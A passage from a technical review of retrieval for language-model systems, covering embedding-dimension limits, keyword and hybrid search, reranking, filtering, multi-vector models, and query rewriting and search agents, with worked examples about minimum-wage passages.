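| Promptriever | 4,096 | 54.3 | 3.0 | 18.9 |
| GritLM | 4,096 | 38.4 | 2.4 | 12.9 |
| Gemini Embedding | 3,072 | 33.7 | 1.6 | 10.0 |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 29.5 | 1.3 | 8.3 |
| Snowflake Arctic Embed | 1,024 | 19.4 | 0.4 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 4,096 | 19.0 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
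| GTE-ModernColBERT | one vector per token | 83.5 | 23.1 | 54.8 |
| BM25 | none | 97.8 | 85.7 | 93.6 |

A person could answer these questions by looking for a word, which is what BM25 does. Qwen3 Embedding scored highest of the six embedding models on BEIR, a widely used set of search tests, but did nearly worst on these questions, so a good general score does not rule out this kind of failure.

BM25's lead depends on the query and document sharing words. Replacing the items in the 46 documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", cut its score by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for Qwen3 Embedding, and put it behind most of the embedding models.

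The experiment also gives evidence that a shortage of dimensions is not the only cause of the failures. The optimiser needed only 12 dimensions to get all pairs of the 46 documents right, yet models with thousands still failed. When Weller and colleagues trained an embedding model further on similar questions about other items, its recall@10 rose to 2.8% at most. Training on the test questions themselves raised it to nearly 100%, so the model's vectors could represent the answers, but it had not learned a rule that carried over to new questions.

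### The reply

Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues at MIT (2026) start from the puzzling fact that models with about 1,000 dimensions successfully search billions of items. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, they ask how large a margin is possible and how many dimensions it takes to get close to that maximum.

If each question has *k* relevant passages and every set of *k* passages must be retrievable, the largest possible margin is about 1 ÷ (2√k), however many dimensions there are. One theorem shows that, for *n* passages, a dimension proportional to *k* log *n* is enough to come close to this margin. The proof takes the best vectors in a very high dimension and projects them into a lower one. For each question, it flips the sign of the irrelevant passage vectors and leaves the relevant ones unchanged. A question vector with margin *m* exists exactly when every weighted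 average of these signed vectors has a length of at least *m*. The projection barely shortens the averages, so suitable question vectors still exist. A second theorem shows that no dimension growing more slowly than *k* log(*n*/*k*) could achieve such a margin for all sets.

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, calculate the same ceiling as a gap between scores, which is about 1 ÷ √k for a large collection. A margin of γ = 0.1 means a gap of 0.2, which no dimension can provide once *k* exceeds 25. Two of the figures above, 425 and 3,296, are therefore minimum dimensions for a task that is impossible at any dimension. With the largest feasible γ, the formula of Weller and colleagues gives about 335 dimensions for *k* = 100 and about 1,900 for *k* = 1,000.

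If no margin is required, 2*k* + 1 dimensions are enough for any number of passages, as Archish S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*. For LIMIT, that is five dimensions. But this result has little practical use, because the guaranteed margin can be far too small for the 32-bit numbers in a typical store, which keep about seven digits. For a million passages and *k* = 2, the margin that Bangachev and colleagues can guarantee for the five-dimensional construction is about 4 × 10⁻²⁶.

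Bangachev and colleagues also repeated the experiment with freely adjusted vectors. Weller and colleagues had used the training formula given in the previous section. With the sigmoid loss, another common formula that treats each pair of question and passage separately, the optimiser succeeded with vectors of about five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of passages. The breaking points at 4 million and 250 million passages therefore depend on the choice of formula and aren't a limit of embeddings as such.

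Weller and colleagues prove that a fixed dimension cannot provide every set with a given margin, and Bangachev and colleagues prove that the dimension needed grows only with the logarithm of the collection's size. The second theorem doesn't specify the constant factor, so a builder can't use it to calculate the dimension a particular store needs.

### What the theorems leave out

Neither side's theorems cover how a model turns a question into the right vector. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) examined this step on 20 test collections in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*. They kept the stored passage vectors fixed and used the right answers to calculate the best vector they could find for each question. These vectors achieved recall above 95% on nearly all the collections, while the embedding models' own question vectors rarely exceeded 50%, even after further training. On BRIGHT, a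 set of questions that take some reasoning to connect with their sources, Qwen3 Embedding reached 98.2% recall on the questions it had trained on and 24.5% on new ones.

The 95% is a generous upper bound, because a vector with hundreds of numbers is easy to fit to one question whose answers are known. Still, the search could have retrieved the passages if the models had produced the right vectors. Wikum and colleagues also construct an artificial task that a small network could solve perfectly, but that a learner restricted to averages over the training data could not learn in any reasonable time. They acknowledge that real search tasks may not resemble it.

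Both sides' theorems about "every set" also cover far more sets of passages than users ask for. Weller and colleagues give the example of QUEST, a test collection of 325,000 documents with 20 relevant ones per question. About 7 × 10⁹¹ sets of 20 documents are possible, but the collection has only 3,357 questions. The wage question needs one or two passages, for which the bound at a million passages is 12 dimensions. So the 2016 passage comes first because the model has not learned to give the year enough weight, not because the vectors have too few dimensions.

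The limit is more likely to matter for questions that combine conditions. Killingback and Zamani (2025), in *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks*, tested eight kinds of complex questions, and the best model's average nDCG@10 was only 0.346. Scores were lowest for questions that join categories with "and", "or" or "not", such as a request for German spy comedies or comedy-drama mysteries from the 2000s. However, they attribute these low scores to the many documents that match part of such a question, which is again a problem of similarity.

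Larger embeddings help to some extent. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) found that quality rises with dimension, with diminishing gains, on tasks like those the model trained on. In product search, *The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026) attributed 40.2% of 500 failed searches to too small a dimension, but that figure depends on people's judgment of why the searches failed. When the researchers shortened the embeddings, easy questions needed only 32 dimensions and the hardest needed 256.

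### Adding keyword search

Keyword search looks for exactly the details that embeddings blur. BM25 gives a passage *p* a score for each word *t* that it shares with the question and adds the scores up. *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (2026) gives the usual formula:

score = Σₜ IDF(t) × f(t,p) × (k₁ + 1) ÷ [f(t,p) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |p| ÷ L)]

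Here f(t,p) is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, |p| is the passage's length and *L* is the average passage length. The setting k₁ controls how quickly repetitions stop adding to the score, and *b* controls how strongly the formula marks down long passages. IDF(t) is the word's weight, which is higher for rarer words. A common version is ln[1 + (N − n + 0.5) ÷ (n + 0.5)], where *N* is the number of passages and *n* is the number that contain the word.

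Suppose a store holds one passage on the minimum wage for each year from 1968 to 2026 for California and for Oregon, 118 passages of equal length. "2015" occurs in 2 passages and has a weight of 3.86. "California" occurs in 59 and has a weight of 0.69. "Minimum" and "wage" occur in all 118 and have weights near zero.

| Passage | Shared words that count | Score |
|---|---|---|
| California, 1 January 2015 | California, 2015 | 4.56 |
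| Oregon, 1 January 2015 | 2015 | 3.86 |
| California, 1 January 2016 | California | 0.69 |

California's other years all tie with 2016 for third place. The year, which barely affected the embedding, now decides the ranking. But the method fails if the right passage is worded differently. For example, the row for 1 July 2014 in the official California table gives the right rate but does not contain "2015", so BM25 would score it no higher than the row for 2016.

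Because the two kinds of search fail on different questions, many systems run both and merge the results, which is called hybrid search. Their scores are not comparable, since a cosine never exceeds 1 and a BM25 score can be any size. Reciprocal rank fusion, a method from 2009, avoids the problem by using only the ranks. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, each passage receives 1 ÷ (60 + rank) from each list, and the program adds these values. Suppose the 2016 passage comes first among those tied for third place:

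| Passage | Rank by embedding | Rank by keyword | Calculation | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 1 January 2015 | 2 | 1 | 1/62 + 1/61 | 0.0325 |
| California, 1 January 2016 | 1 | 3 | 1/61 + 1/63 | 0.0323 |

The right passage now comes first, but only narrowly. If the 2016 passage had been second in the keyword list, the two would have tied. The method doesn't account for how far ahead a passage is, so the right passage's lead of 4.56 to 0.69 in the keyword list had no more effect than a small lead would have.

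The alternative is to rescale the scores in each list to run from 0 to 1 and average them. In the vector example, the cosines were 0.96 for the 2016 passage, 0.936 for the 2015 passage and 0.48 for the unrelated passage, which has no keyword score. The 2015 passage, which is the right one, now gets 0.98 and the 2016 passage gets 0.58.

*Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (2026) compared averaging rescaled scores with rank fusion as ways to combine BM25 with seven embedding models on BRIGHT. For models of middling quality, averaging was more reliable and rank fusion gave smaller gains. For the strongest models, adding BM25 could make the results worse, because it ranked passages higher when they shared words with the question but did not answer it. The study recommends adding BM25 only to models with an nDCG@10 below about 20 out of 100 on BRIGHT. Questions in BRIGHT share few words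 with the right passages, so keyword search may help more in a collection full of names, dates and product codes.

*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) matched variants of names by embedding and by shared runs of letters. An embedding places "OKC" near "Oklahoma City" even though they share no such runs. But it may place the misspelling "Montegomery" far from "Montgomery", which letter matching finds easily. Accuracy was lower on every test of names with 30 candidates from the embedding search alone than with 30 from each method. Using 60 embedding candidates made up the difference on average, but not for short names.

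Adding keyword search to vector search takes almost no extra time. In *ShopEase* (2026), a customer-support system, BM25 keyword search took 0.5 milliseconds on average and vector search took 46. However, the operator has to keep a second index up to date. Hybrid search also doesn't protect against planted passages, because a passage that repeats the user's question word for word will rank high in both the keyword and vector results.

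### Reading the candidates again

A reranker, usually a cross-encoder model, scores each question and passage as a pair. Because it takes both as input together, every word in the question can affect how it processes every word in the passage, so a mismatch such as 2015 in one and 2016 in the other is more likely to lower the score. The model has to run once for each pair and can't do any of the scoring before the question arrives, so systems use it only on the best candidates from a faster search.

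Weller and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model, the 46 documents and all 1,000 questions from LIMIT in one prompt, and it found both right documents every time. The best embedding model scored 54.3%. However, a collection of 50,000 documents may not fit into a prompt, and a reranker cannot recover a passage that the first search left out. Consistent with this, reranking in *CeQe* (2026) improved nDCG@10 more than recall@100.

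How long reranking takes depends on the model and the number of candidates. In CeQe, reranking 128 passages took 44 milliseconds with a small model and 410 with a larger one on the same graphics processor. In ShopEase, reranking raised the average search time from 42 milliseconds to between 142 and 249 without making the system more accurate at sorting customers' requests. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (2026) tested rerankers for finding earlier questions whose stored answers could be reused, and none improved on an embedding model built for that task.

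Reranking can save time overall if the system then gives the language model fewer passages. In *RAGMark* (2026), reranking ten passages took 24 milliseconds, but one model began its answer 49% sooner because its prompt was shorter. Answer quality, measured by overlap with reference answers, hardly changed.

Rerankers do not reliably catch a wrong date or place either. *Joint Constraint Aggregation for Qualifier-Sensitive Retrieval-Augmented QA* (2026) used two of them, without further training, to choose between candidate answers to questions that depend on such details. The stronger one did better on the hard cases, though not consistently on all questions, and both did much worse than the paper's own method, which uses a 30-billion-parameter language model. A builder should therefore test a reranker on pairs of passages that differ only in the year or the place before relying on it.

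### Filtering by date, place or name

A filter removes passages by their labels, however similar they are to the question. If each passage in the store is labelled with a state and a period of validity, the program can search only those for California that applied on 1 January 2015. This excludes the 2016 passage. In the table of shared names above, a perfect filter, which limited the search to papers with the right name, raised MiniLM's success rate from 24.4% to 74.0%.

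But the labels have to fit the question. A filter for the year 2015 would remove the passage "from 1 July 2014", which gives the right rate, so each passage needs a start and an end date. The store also needs a rule for undated text, such as the old sentence that gives the wage as $8.00. If undated passages are included, the search could return an outdated figure, but excluding them may remove the only answer.

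Filtering by label also requires working out from the question which label applies, and Subedi and colleagues show that mistakes here can make answers worse. They used a program to assign each question to one category of documents. In the Wyoming system, this raised the share of the first ten results from the right category from 77% to 85%, but recall fell from 0.93 to 0.86 and the answers were correct no more often. On a mixed collection from nine public sources, where the right category was harder to guess, a similar filter cut the share of correct answers from 78.2% to 56.4%.

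The safer version compares the question with the average embedding of each category, searches both the closest categories and the whole store, and merges the results by rank fusion. A wrong guess about the category then adds irrelevant passages but removes nothing from the search. On the mixed collection, 82.7% of the answers were correct. This version suits categories that a program has to guess, while a strict filter suits labels that the question states, such as a date or a product number.

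### Several vectors per passage

The last remedy changes the embedding itself. A multi-vector model such as GTE-ModernColBERT keeps one vector for each token instead of averaging them into one. To score a passage, the program takes each token of the question, finds the most similar token in the passage, and adds up these best matches:

score(q, p) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · pⱼ)

In the 2016 passage, the best match for the token "2015" is probably "2016", which scores lower than an exact match would. A single vector blends this difference with everything else, but here it stays a separate term in the sum.

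On the full LIMIT collection, GTE-ModernColBERT had a recall@100 of 54.8%, against 18.9% for the best single-vector model. After Wikum and colleagues trained GTE-ModernColBERT further on LIMIT questions, its recall on new questions rose to 99.8%. Qwen3 Embedding reached 6.8% after the same kind of training.

Theoretical work also supports this. Garg and Shiragur (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, describe tasks for which a single vector would have to grow exponentially with the size of the problem, while several vectors of moderate size are enough. On ANDOR, a test they built from these tasks, training improved multi-vector models substantially and single-vector models only slightly. But they designed the tasks to be hard for single vectors, as Weller and colleagues did with LIMIT, so the gap on ordinary questions may be much smaller.

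The main drawback of multi-vector models is storage. A 300-token passage with 128 numbers per token needs 38,400 numbers, compared with 1,024 for a typical single embedding. Scoring is slower too, so builders often use these models only to reorder the results of a first search. Even then, they can be slow. In *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching*, a multi-vector model took longer than somewhat larger cross-encoders.

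All of these remedies work with the question as the user typed it. If somebody asks only for "the minimum wage in California", the question contains no year for a keyword search to match, a filter to apply or a reranker to compare. The system can use a year only if it adds one to the question before searching.

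## Ways of rewriting a question before the search

Query rewriting turns the user's question into one or more search texts, which the program uses instead of the question or alongside it. The rewriter is usually a language model. The model that writes the answer should still receive the original question, so that if a bad rewrite leads to the wrong passages, the model can compare them with what the user asked.

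### Why a question can be a poor search text

Users type short questions and leave out details, such as the year in "minimum wage in California".

Users also word things differently from the documents. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Docs Before Rewriting*, describe a user who writes "my wife and I" and names an employer, SUMEC Co. Ltd. The relevant financial rule uses the terms "immediate family members" and "State-controlled Mixed Ownership Enterprises". Ordinary rephrasing failed to find the rule because a rewriter has to know SUMEC's company type and that the rules differ by type.

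In a conversation, a question may also depend on what came before. "And in Oregon?" contains neither the subject nor the date.

### Rephrasing and adding keywords

In plain rephrasing, the rewriter turns the question into another with the same meaning, and the program embeds the new one. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Trees*, use this for a second attempt. Their system tells the model to return "None" if the passages don't contain enough evidence, and if it does, the system searches again with synonyms.

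A rephrased question can lose a detail or the link between two details. In *Query Rewriting for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Ma, Gong and colleagues (2023) give the example of a question about which 2000 movie includes the song "All Star". ChatGPT shortened it to *movie "All Star" 2000*, and the web search missed the answer. A small model they trained wrote *2000 movie "All Star" song*, and that search found it. They attribute the failure to the distance between the year and "movie", but the failed query also lacked the word "song".

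Another method keeps the question and adds keywords to it. *InfiniSearch* (Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers, 2026) is a tool for searching the huge text collections that language models learn from. It uses a model to pick out the main terms of a question, then generate about five alternatives for each term and ten associated terms for the whole question. For "vicarious trauma" it adds "secondary traumatic stress", "compassion fatigue" and "burnout prevention". This mainly helps keyword search, which otherwise misses synonyms.

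Broad words added to a question can match too many documents. In one collection, "vicarious trauma" has only 600 matches, but "career" has millions. Adding terms there found more of the relevant documents but also raised the number of matches from 2.1 million to 3.8 million, although a question had only 228 relevant documents on average. To limit this effect, *Query Expansion by Prompting Large Language Models* (2023) repeats the original question five times in the search text, so its words count for more than the added ones. In vector search, the added words share one embedding with the question, which probably leaves less room for a detail such as the year.

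### Searching with a made-up answer

A passage that answers a question usually looks more like another answer than like the question. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, use this in a method they call HyDE (hypothetical document embeddings):

1. A language model receives the question and an instruction to write a paragraph that answers it.
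2. The model writes *N* such paragraphs, which differ because it chooses its words partly at random.
3. An embedding model embeds each paragraph, and the program averages the results, optionally with the embedding of the question itself.
4. The store returns the real passages nearest to this average.

With the question included, the search vector is

v = [f(d₁) + … + f(d_N) + f(q)] ÷ (N + 1)

where *f* is the embedding model, *d* stands for the made-up paragraphs and *q* for the question. The paragraphs serve only for the search, and the user never sees them.

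The paragraphs may contain false statements. Gao and colleagues expect the embedding to filter these out because it loses detail, but the same loss can blur a date the user asked about. If the embedding keeps a false detail, the search shifts towards passages that resemble it.

The invented vectors from the section on embeddings illustrate this. The question scored 0.96 with the 2016 passage and 0.936 with the right one, about 2015. Suppose the model writes one paragraph about the 2016 increase, with the same embedding as the 2016 passage. Averaging that embedding with the question's gives scores of 0.99 for the 2016 passage and 0.88 for the 2015 one. If the paragraph is instead about 2015 and has the same embedding as the right passage, the scores are 0.89 for 2016 and 0.98 for 2015. So what the model learned in training, right or wrong, affects which passages it later receives as evidence.

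Averaging also relies on the question having one meaning, and Gao and colleagues leave ambiguous questions to later work. If the user gives no year, the paragraphs may describe different years, and their average may not be close to a paragraph about the right year.

*Query2doc* (Wang, Yang and Wei, 2023) always keeps the question in the search text and adds a passage written by a language model. The model sees four example questions with their passages, then writes one passage of at most 128 tokens. For vector search, Query2doc joins the question and the passage and embeds them as one text. For BM25, it repeats the question five times before adding the passage.

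The repetition matters when the model's passage is wrong. Suppose that only the 2016 passage for California, among the 118 wage passages in the BM25 example, contains "$10.00", which gives that figure a weight of 4.37. The model writes, "On 1 January 2015, California's minimum wage was $10.00 an hour."

| Search text | Score of California 2015 | Score of California 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 4.56 | 0.69 |
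| Made-up answer alone | 4.56 | 5.07 |
| Question five times, then made-up answer | 27.3 | 8.5 |

The made-up answer has the right date, but searching with it alone ranks the wrong passage first. Wang, Yang and Wei also found that, with keyword search, the made-up passage alone did worse than the question alone, while the two together did much better than either.

In one reported passage, the model was asked who sings the theme song of the television series *Monk*. It correctly named Randy Newman but wrote that the song had been in use since the show's 2002 premiere. The song only became the theme in 2003. The wrong year did little harm to a search for the singer, but it could mislead a search for the year.

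### Whether the model already knew the answer

If the model already knows the answer, the search only has to find a passage that repeats it. Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, suspected that this effect, which they call knowledge leakage, explains much of the success of searching with made-up answers on standard tests. The documents in those tests often come from Wikipedia and other web pages that models have trained on.

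They tested Query2doc and HyDE on three collections of claims to be checked, with seven language models writing the passages. GPT-4o-mini compared every sentence of a generated passage with the evidence that annotators had marked for the claim. A claim counted as a match if the evidence implied at least one sentence. Between 28% and 84% of claims matched, depending on the collection, method and model. The table gives recall@5, in per cent, with passages by GPT-4o-mini.

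| Method and collection | Claim alone, all claims | Made-up passage, matching claims | Made-up passage, other claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query2doc, Wikipedia | 31.0 | 40.5 | 23.8 |
| HyDE, Wikipedia | 26.8 | 40.0 | 23.4 |
| Query2doc, research abstracts | 51.2 | 63.3 | 45.9 |
| HyDE, research abstracts | 55.1 | 68.4 | 50.8 |

The made-up passages seem to help only when they contain some of the evidence. But the table does not prove that they made searches worse for claims without a match, because those claims may be harder for any search and the first column covers all claims. The matching test can also count too much as a match. Yoon and colleagues removed sentences that copied the claim almost word for word, but a paraphrase of a true claim could still count, even though the model had added no knowledge.

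*Corpus-Steered Query Expansion with Large Language Models* (Lei, Cao and colleagues, 2024) compared searches for the same questions with and without made-up answers. The questions and passages were newer than GPT-3.5, the model that wrote the answers, so its training data could not have included them. The made-up answers lowered the nDCG@10 of keyword search from 68.4 to 62.0. For example, when asked for the screen resolution of the Vision Pro, Apple's headset, the model described a program of the same name for eye specialists and wrote that software has no screen resolution. *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries* (Abe, Takeoka and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the approach fails when the model lacks knowledge of the topic.

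A company's internal manuals are more like those new questions than like Wikipedia, so a builder should not expect the gains from public tests to carry over to private documents.

### Rewriting after a first search

The rewriter need not rely only on its training if it first sees some of the collection. *Large Language Models are Strong Zero-Shot Retriever* (Shen, Long and colleagues, 2023) describes LameR, a method that first uses BM25 to find ten passages for the original question. The model receives the question and these passages, with a warning that most of them are wrong, and writes five answers. LameR then puts a copy of the question before each answer and searches again with BM25, so it uses no embeddings.

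If one of the ten passages is right, the model can summarise it. Shen and colleagues argue that even wrong passages help, because they show the model the collection's subject, style and units. In the wage store, for instance, they would show that the rates are hourly. But if the 2016 passage is among the ten and the 2015 passage is not, the model may copy $10.00 into its answers, and the second search will look for that figure.

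Lei and colleagues' own method, CSQE, gives the model less freedom. The model selects the relevant documents among the first ten results and copies their most important sentences. If it finds no relevant document, it copies nothing. In a check of 1,000 copied sentences, 830 matched the source word for word. The new search text combines the question, the copied sentences and some made-up answers. For vector search, the program embeds each added text separately and averages the vectors with the question's, as in HyDE.

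Copying sentences into the next search instead of generating them prevents invented facts, but a copied sentence can still be out of scope. "California's minimum wage rose to $10.00 on 1 January 2016" may be an exact copy of a true sentence, but when the question is about another year, it adds the wrong year and the wrong rate to the search.

### Several searches for one question

A rewriter can also write several versions of a question. Wang, Cao and colleagues embed each version separately, retrieve the nearest passages for each, and keep the best ones from the combined results. One version can retrieve a passage that another misses. However, passages retrieved by a version that omits a detail such as the year compete for the same few places in the prompt. According to *Beyond the limitation of a single query* (2025), adding a second version brings the largest gain, and versions from an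 untrained rewriter can add more noise than useful results. Including the original question ensures that at least one search text has all the user's details.

Splitting is for questions that need more than one fact. The rewriter returns sub-questions, and the program embeds and searches each separately. Shi and colleagues distinguish two main patterns:

- **Parallel.** The earlier question about the rise in California's minimum wage from 2015 to 2016 becomes one question about each date, and the program can search for both at once.
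- **Sequential.** One of their examples asks who played the girlfriend of Chance's voice actor in *Back to the Future*, where Chance is a character in another film, *Homeward Bound*. The system has to find the voice actor before it can search for the girlfriend.

Splitting a question can fail if a sub-question loses a condition, such as the state. When sub-questions are answered in sequence, a wrong first answer also sends every later search to the wrong subject. To guard against both errors, Shi and colleagues generate five possible splits and keep one with the most common number of sub-questions and levels. They also generate five answers to each sub-question and keep the most frequent. But comparing the number of sub-questions and levels cannot detect a missing date, and five answers based on the same wrong passage will agree with each other.

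### Completing a follow-up question

A rewriter can use the conversation to turn the latest question into one that makes sense on its own, which the program embeds. For example, after a question about another state's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, "And in Oregon?" becomes "What was Oregon's minimum wage on 1 January 2015?"

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Synthetic Query Rewrites Capture User Intent Better than Humans*, found that completing users' follow-up questions before the search greatly improved retrieval. The mean reciprocal rank of the right document within the first five results was 0.09 with the questions exactly as users typed them, 0.38 when people completed them, and 0.43 when GPT-4o did.

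People also make mistakes when rewriting questions. In a conversation about alpacas, an annotator took the user's "their" to mean camelids, the wider family that includes camels, and wrote a question about the wrong animals. Another mistake is to carry over a detail that no longer applies. Suppose a user asks about 2015 and then asks "What do I have to pay my staff now?" If the rewriter adds "1 January 2015" to the second question, the search will return an outdated rate.

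Zheng and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the right document and the answer while it completed the question, and the score rose to 0.61. Some of that gain is leakage. On average, about 10% of the new names in these rewrites came only from the answer or its document, compared with 6% when the model was not given them. A working system would not have the answer in advance. The researchers trained a smaller model on these rewrites, and it receives only the conversation when it is in use.

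### Training a rewriter

Training the rewriter for this job goes back to Ma and colleagues, who left the search engine and the answering model unchanged and trained a small model to write the searches:

1. ChatGPT rewrote the questions in a training set.
2. They kept the rewrites that led the answering model to a correct answer, and trained T5-large, a model with 770 million parameters, to imitate them.
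3. T5 then wrote its own rewrites. After each, the program ran the search, let the answering model answer, calculated a reward and adjusted T5 to make rewrites with high rewards more likely.

For questions with short answers, the reward was

R = EM + λ_f F1 + λ_h Hit − β KL

EM is 1 if the answer matches the reference exactly, and F1 measures how many words they share. Hit is 1 if the retrieved text contains the right answer and −1 if not. The last term, KL, measures how far the rewriter has moved from its starting point and keeps it from changing too much. The λs and β are weights.

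This reward doesn't measure whether the passage fits the question. Massachusetts also had a minimum wage of $9.00 on 1 January 2015, so a rewrite that dropped "California" and retrieved the Massachusetts passage could earn the full reward. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a rewriter trained on one task is harder to transfer to others.

Wang, Cao and colleagues first train the rewriter on the collection so that it learns terms such as "immediate family members". They then train it on rewrites that GPT-4o produced when given each question with its answer. Training on the collection improved the searches but not the answers given without retrieval, perhaps because a good search needs the right vocabulary but not the exact facts.

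### What happens to the date

The table shows three of the methods applied to the running example, with invented rewrites. For the follow-up, the user first asks about California on 1 January 2015 and then types "And in Oregon?"

| Method | Rewrite that keeps "1 January 2015" | Rewrite that loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "California state minimum wage rate in effect on 1 January 2015" | "California minimum wage history" |
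| Made-up answer | "On 1 January 2015, California's minimum wage was $10.00 an hour." | "California raised its minimum wage to $10.00 an hour in 2016." |
| Completing a follow-up | "What was Oregon's minimum wage on 1 January 2015?" | "What is Oregon's minimum wage?" |

Losing the date usually makes the search worse, but a search for the wage history might find the July 2014 row of the official California table, which gives the right rate, more easily than a search for the exact date. The made-up answer that keeps the date contains a false rate, which can lead the search to favour the 2016 passage.

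A program can compare the dates, numbers and names in the question and the rewrite, and reject any rewrite that drops one. This would catch the first two rewrites in the right-hand column. It would miss the third, because "And in Oregon?" has no date to compare, and it would also miss the false rate in the left-hand column. These checks are worth building because, as Tang and colleagues point out, a rewriter cannot detect its own mistakes. A search with a bad rewrite still returns passages, and the model still writes an answer.

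### An agent that writes its own searches

A model with a search tool, often called an agent, can rewrite the question again after each search. The setup in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) is typical:

1. The agent writes a search text.
2. The tool returns five results, each with a title and a 500-character preview.
3. The agent can open any of them and read up to 6,000 characters.
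4. It then answers or searches again, for up to 20 rounds.

The agent in *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (2026) is instructed never to run nearly the same search twice. After a poor result, it should reword the search, add a name, date or number from earlier results, ask a narrower question, or stop and answer.

Adding details from earlier results to the search text helps if those results are right. *Bridging Static and Agentic RAG for Taiwanese Historical Question Answering* (2026) describes an agent that searched more than once for 68 of 120 questions. For 18 questions, it found the right document only after the first round. In one successful case, its third search returned an uninformative passage, so it put the missing date back into the search text and found the right passage on the fourth. In another case, it needed a "final actual total" but searched for "total amount allocated", and so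 retrieved a separate, later transfer.

An early wrong result can steer later searches because the agent writes each one with the earlier results still in its prompt. If the first search returns only California's minimum wage for 2016, the agent might next search for "California minimum wage $10.00" to check it, and find more pages with that figure, including one about Berkeley. These pages would seem to confirm the figure, although the agent had put it in the query.

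*BOUND* (2026) calls this persistent search drift. In one form, a person or thing mentioned in the results replaces the original subject, as when an agent meant to search for Einstein pursues another physicist, Lenard. In another, the agent drops a condition, such as the year of an award. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) also found cases in which an agent picked a wrong candidate early and kept it through later checks.

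Drift can also start with the wording of the question. In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026), researchers reworded questions that need several searches and compared the agent's sub-questions with those it wrote for the original wording. The more the sub-questions differed, the more often the search missed the right documents, and the misses became more frequent with each step.

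More searching doesn't necessarily fix the problem. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) attributes missed evidence mainly to the agents' queries rather than the search engine. After an agent had found a correct document, 58% to 74% of its later search steps added no new evidence. Limiting the number of search rounds reduces this waste. The builder can also repeat the original question, with its state and date, before every search so the agent can compare each new query with it.

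## When rewriting finds better passages and when worse ones

Rewriting a query can make retrieval worse as well as better. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, it greatly improved some searches, mostly ones that had been finding poor results, and damaged others that had worked well with the user's own words.

### One instruction, three collections

Kotte (2026) tested plain rephrasing in *Not All Queries Need Rewriting*. A small language model, Ministral 8B, was told to make each question clearer and add relevant context without changing its intent. It had no access to the documents, and the search used its version instead of the original question.

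The test used 648 financial questions (FiQA), 300 scientific claims (SciFact) and 50 questions about COVID-19 (TREC-COVID). Kotte searched with two embedding models, MPNet and BGE, each in its standard form and after further training on financial questions. The table gives nDCG@10 before and after rewriting.

| Embedding model | Financial questions | Scientific claims | COVID-19 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
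| MPNet | 0.500 → 0.448 | 0.656 → 0.655 | 0.513 → 0.559 |
| BGE | 0.391 → 0.357 | 0.738 → 0.753 | 0.672 → 0.683 |
| MPNet, trained further | 0.507 → 0.452 | 0.658 → 0.659 | 0.509 → 0.563 |
| BGE, trained further | 0.408 → 0.383 | 0.742 → 0.734 | 0.722 → 0.717 |

On average, rewriting lowered the score by 9.0% on the financial questions, raised it by 5.1% on the COVID-19 questions and left it almost unchanged on the scientific claims. The financial loss is too large to be chance, and it remained at about 8% when GPT-4o-mini wrote the rewrites and when Ministral generated them without randomness. The COVID-19 gain is less certain because it rests on only 50 questions. For MPNet, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is 0.001 to 0.094.

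These averages combine gains and losses on individual questions. With the standard MPNet, rewriting worsened results for 225 of the 648 financial questions and improved them for 122. Rewriting helped overall on the COVID-19 questions, improving results for 30, but it worsened them for 16, nearly a third of all the COVID-19 questions.

### How a rewrite loses the right passage

Kotte read the 20 financial questions that lost the most and found four patterns.

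| What the rewriter did | Question | Rewrite | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped a technical term | "Is it possible to transfer stock into my Roth IRA?" | "How can I rollover stock into my Roth IRA?" | 1.0 → 0 |
| Invented a context | "How does 'taking over payments' work?" | "What is the process for 'taking over payments' in e-commerce platforms?" | 0.83 → 0 |
| Narrowed the question | "Tax: 1099 paper form" | "Form 1099-NEC tax filing instructions" | 0.63 → 0 |
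| Made the wording formal | "Does doing your 'research'/'homework' on stocks make any sense?" | "Is conducting independent research on stocks beneficial?" | 1.0 → 0 |

A score of 0 means that no relevant document was left in the first ten results. In the first case, the relevant document uses the word "transfer" and never "rollover". The rewrite also asks a slightly different question, because "rollover" has its own technical meaning for Roth IRAs, a type of US retirement account. In the last case, the document uses the phrase "doing your homework", which the rewriter removed from the query as too informal.

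A rewriter can also bring in out-of-scope passages by inventing context or narrowing the question. If a user asks for "the minimum wage in California" and the rewriter adds "in 2016", the search will favour the passage for a year the user never mentioned. Abe and colleagues report that adding text written by a language model to the query also fails on ambiguous questions.

Scores for the COVID-19 questions improved when a rewrite brought their wording closer to that of the documents. One question used "2019-nCOV", an early name for the virus, while most of the documents say "COVID-19". Changing the name raised the question's score from 0.32 to 0.87. Changing "rapid testing" to "rapid diagnostic tests" raised another question's score from 0.21 to 0.54.

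### How much the wording explains

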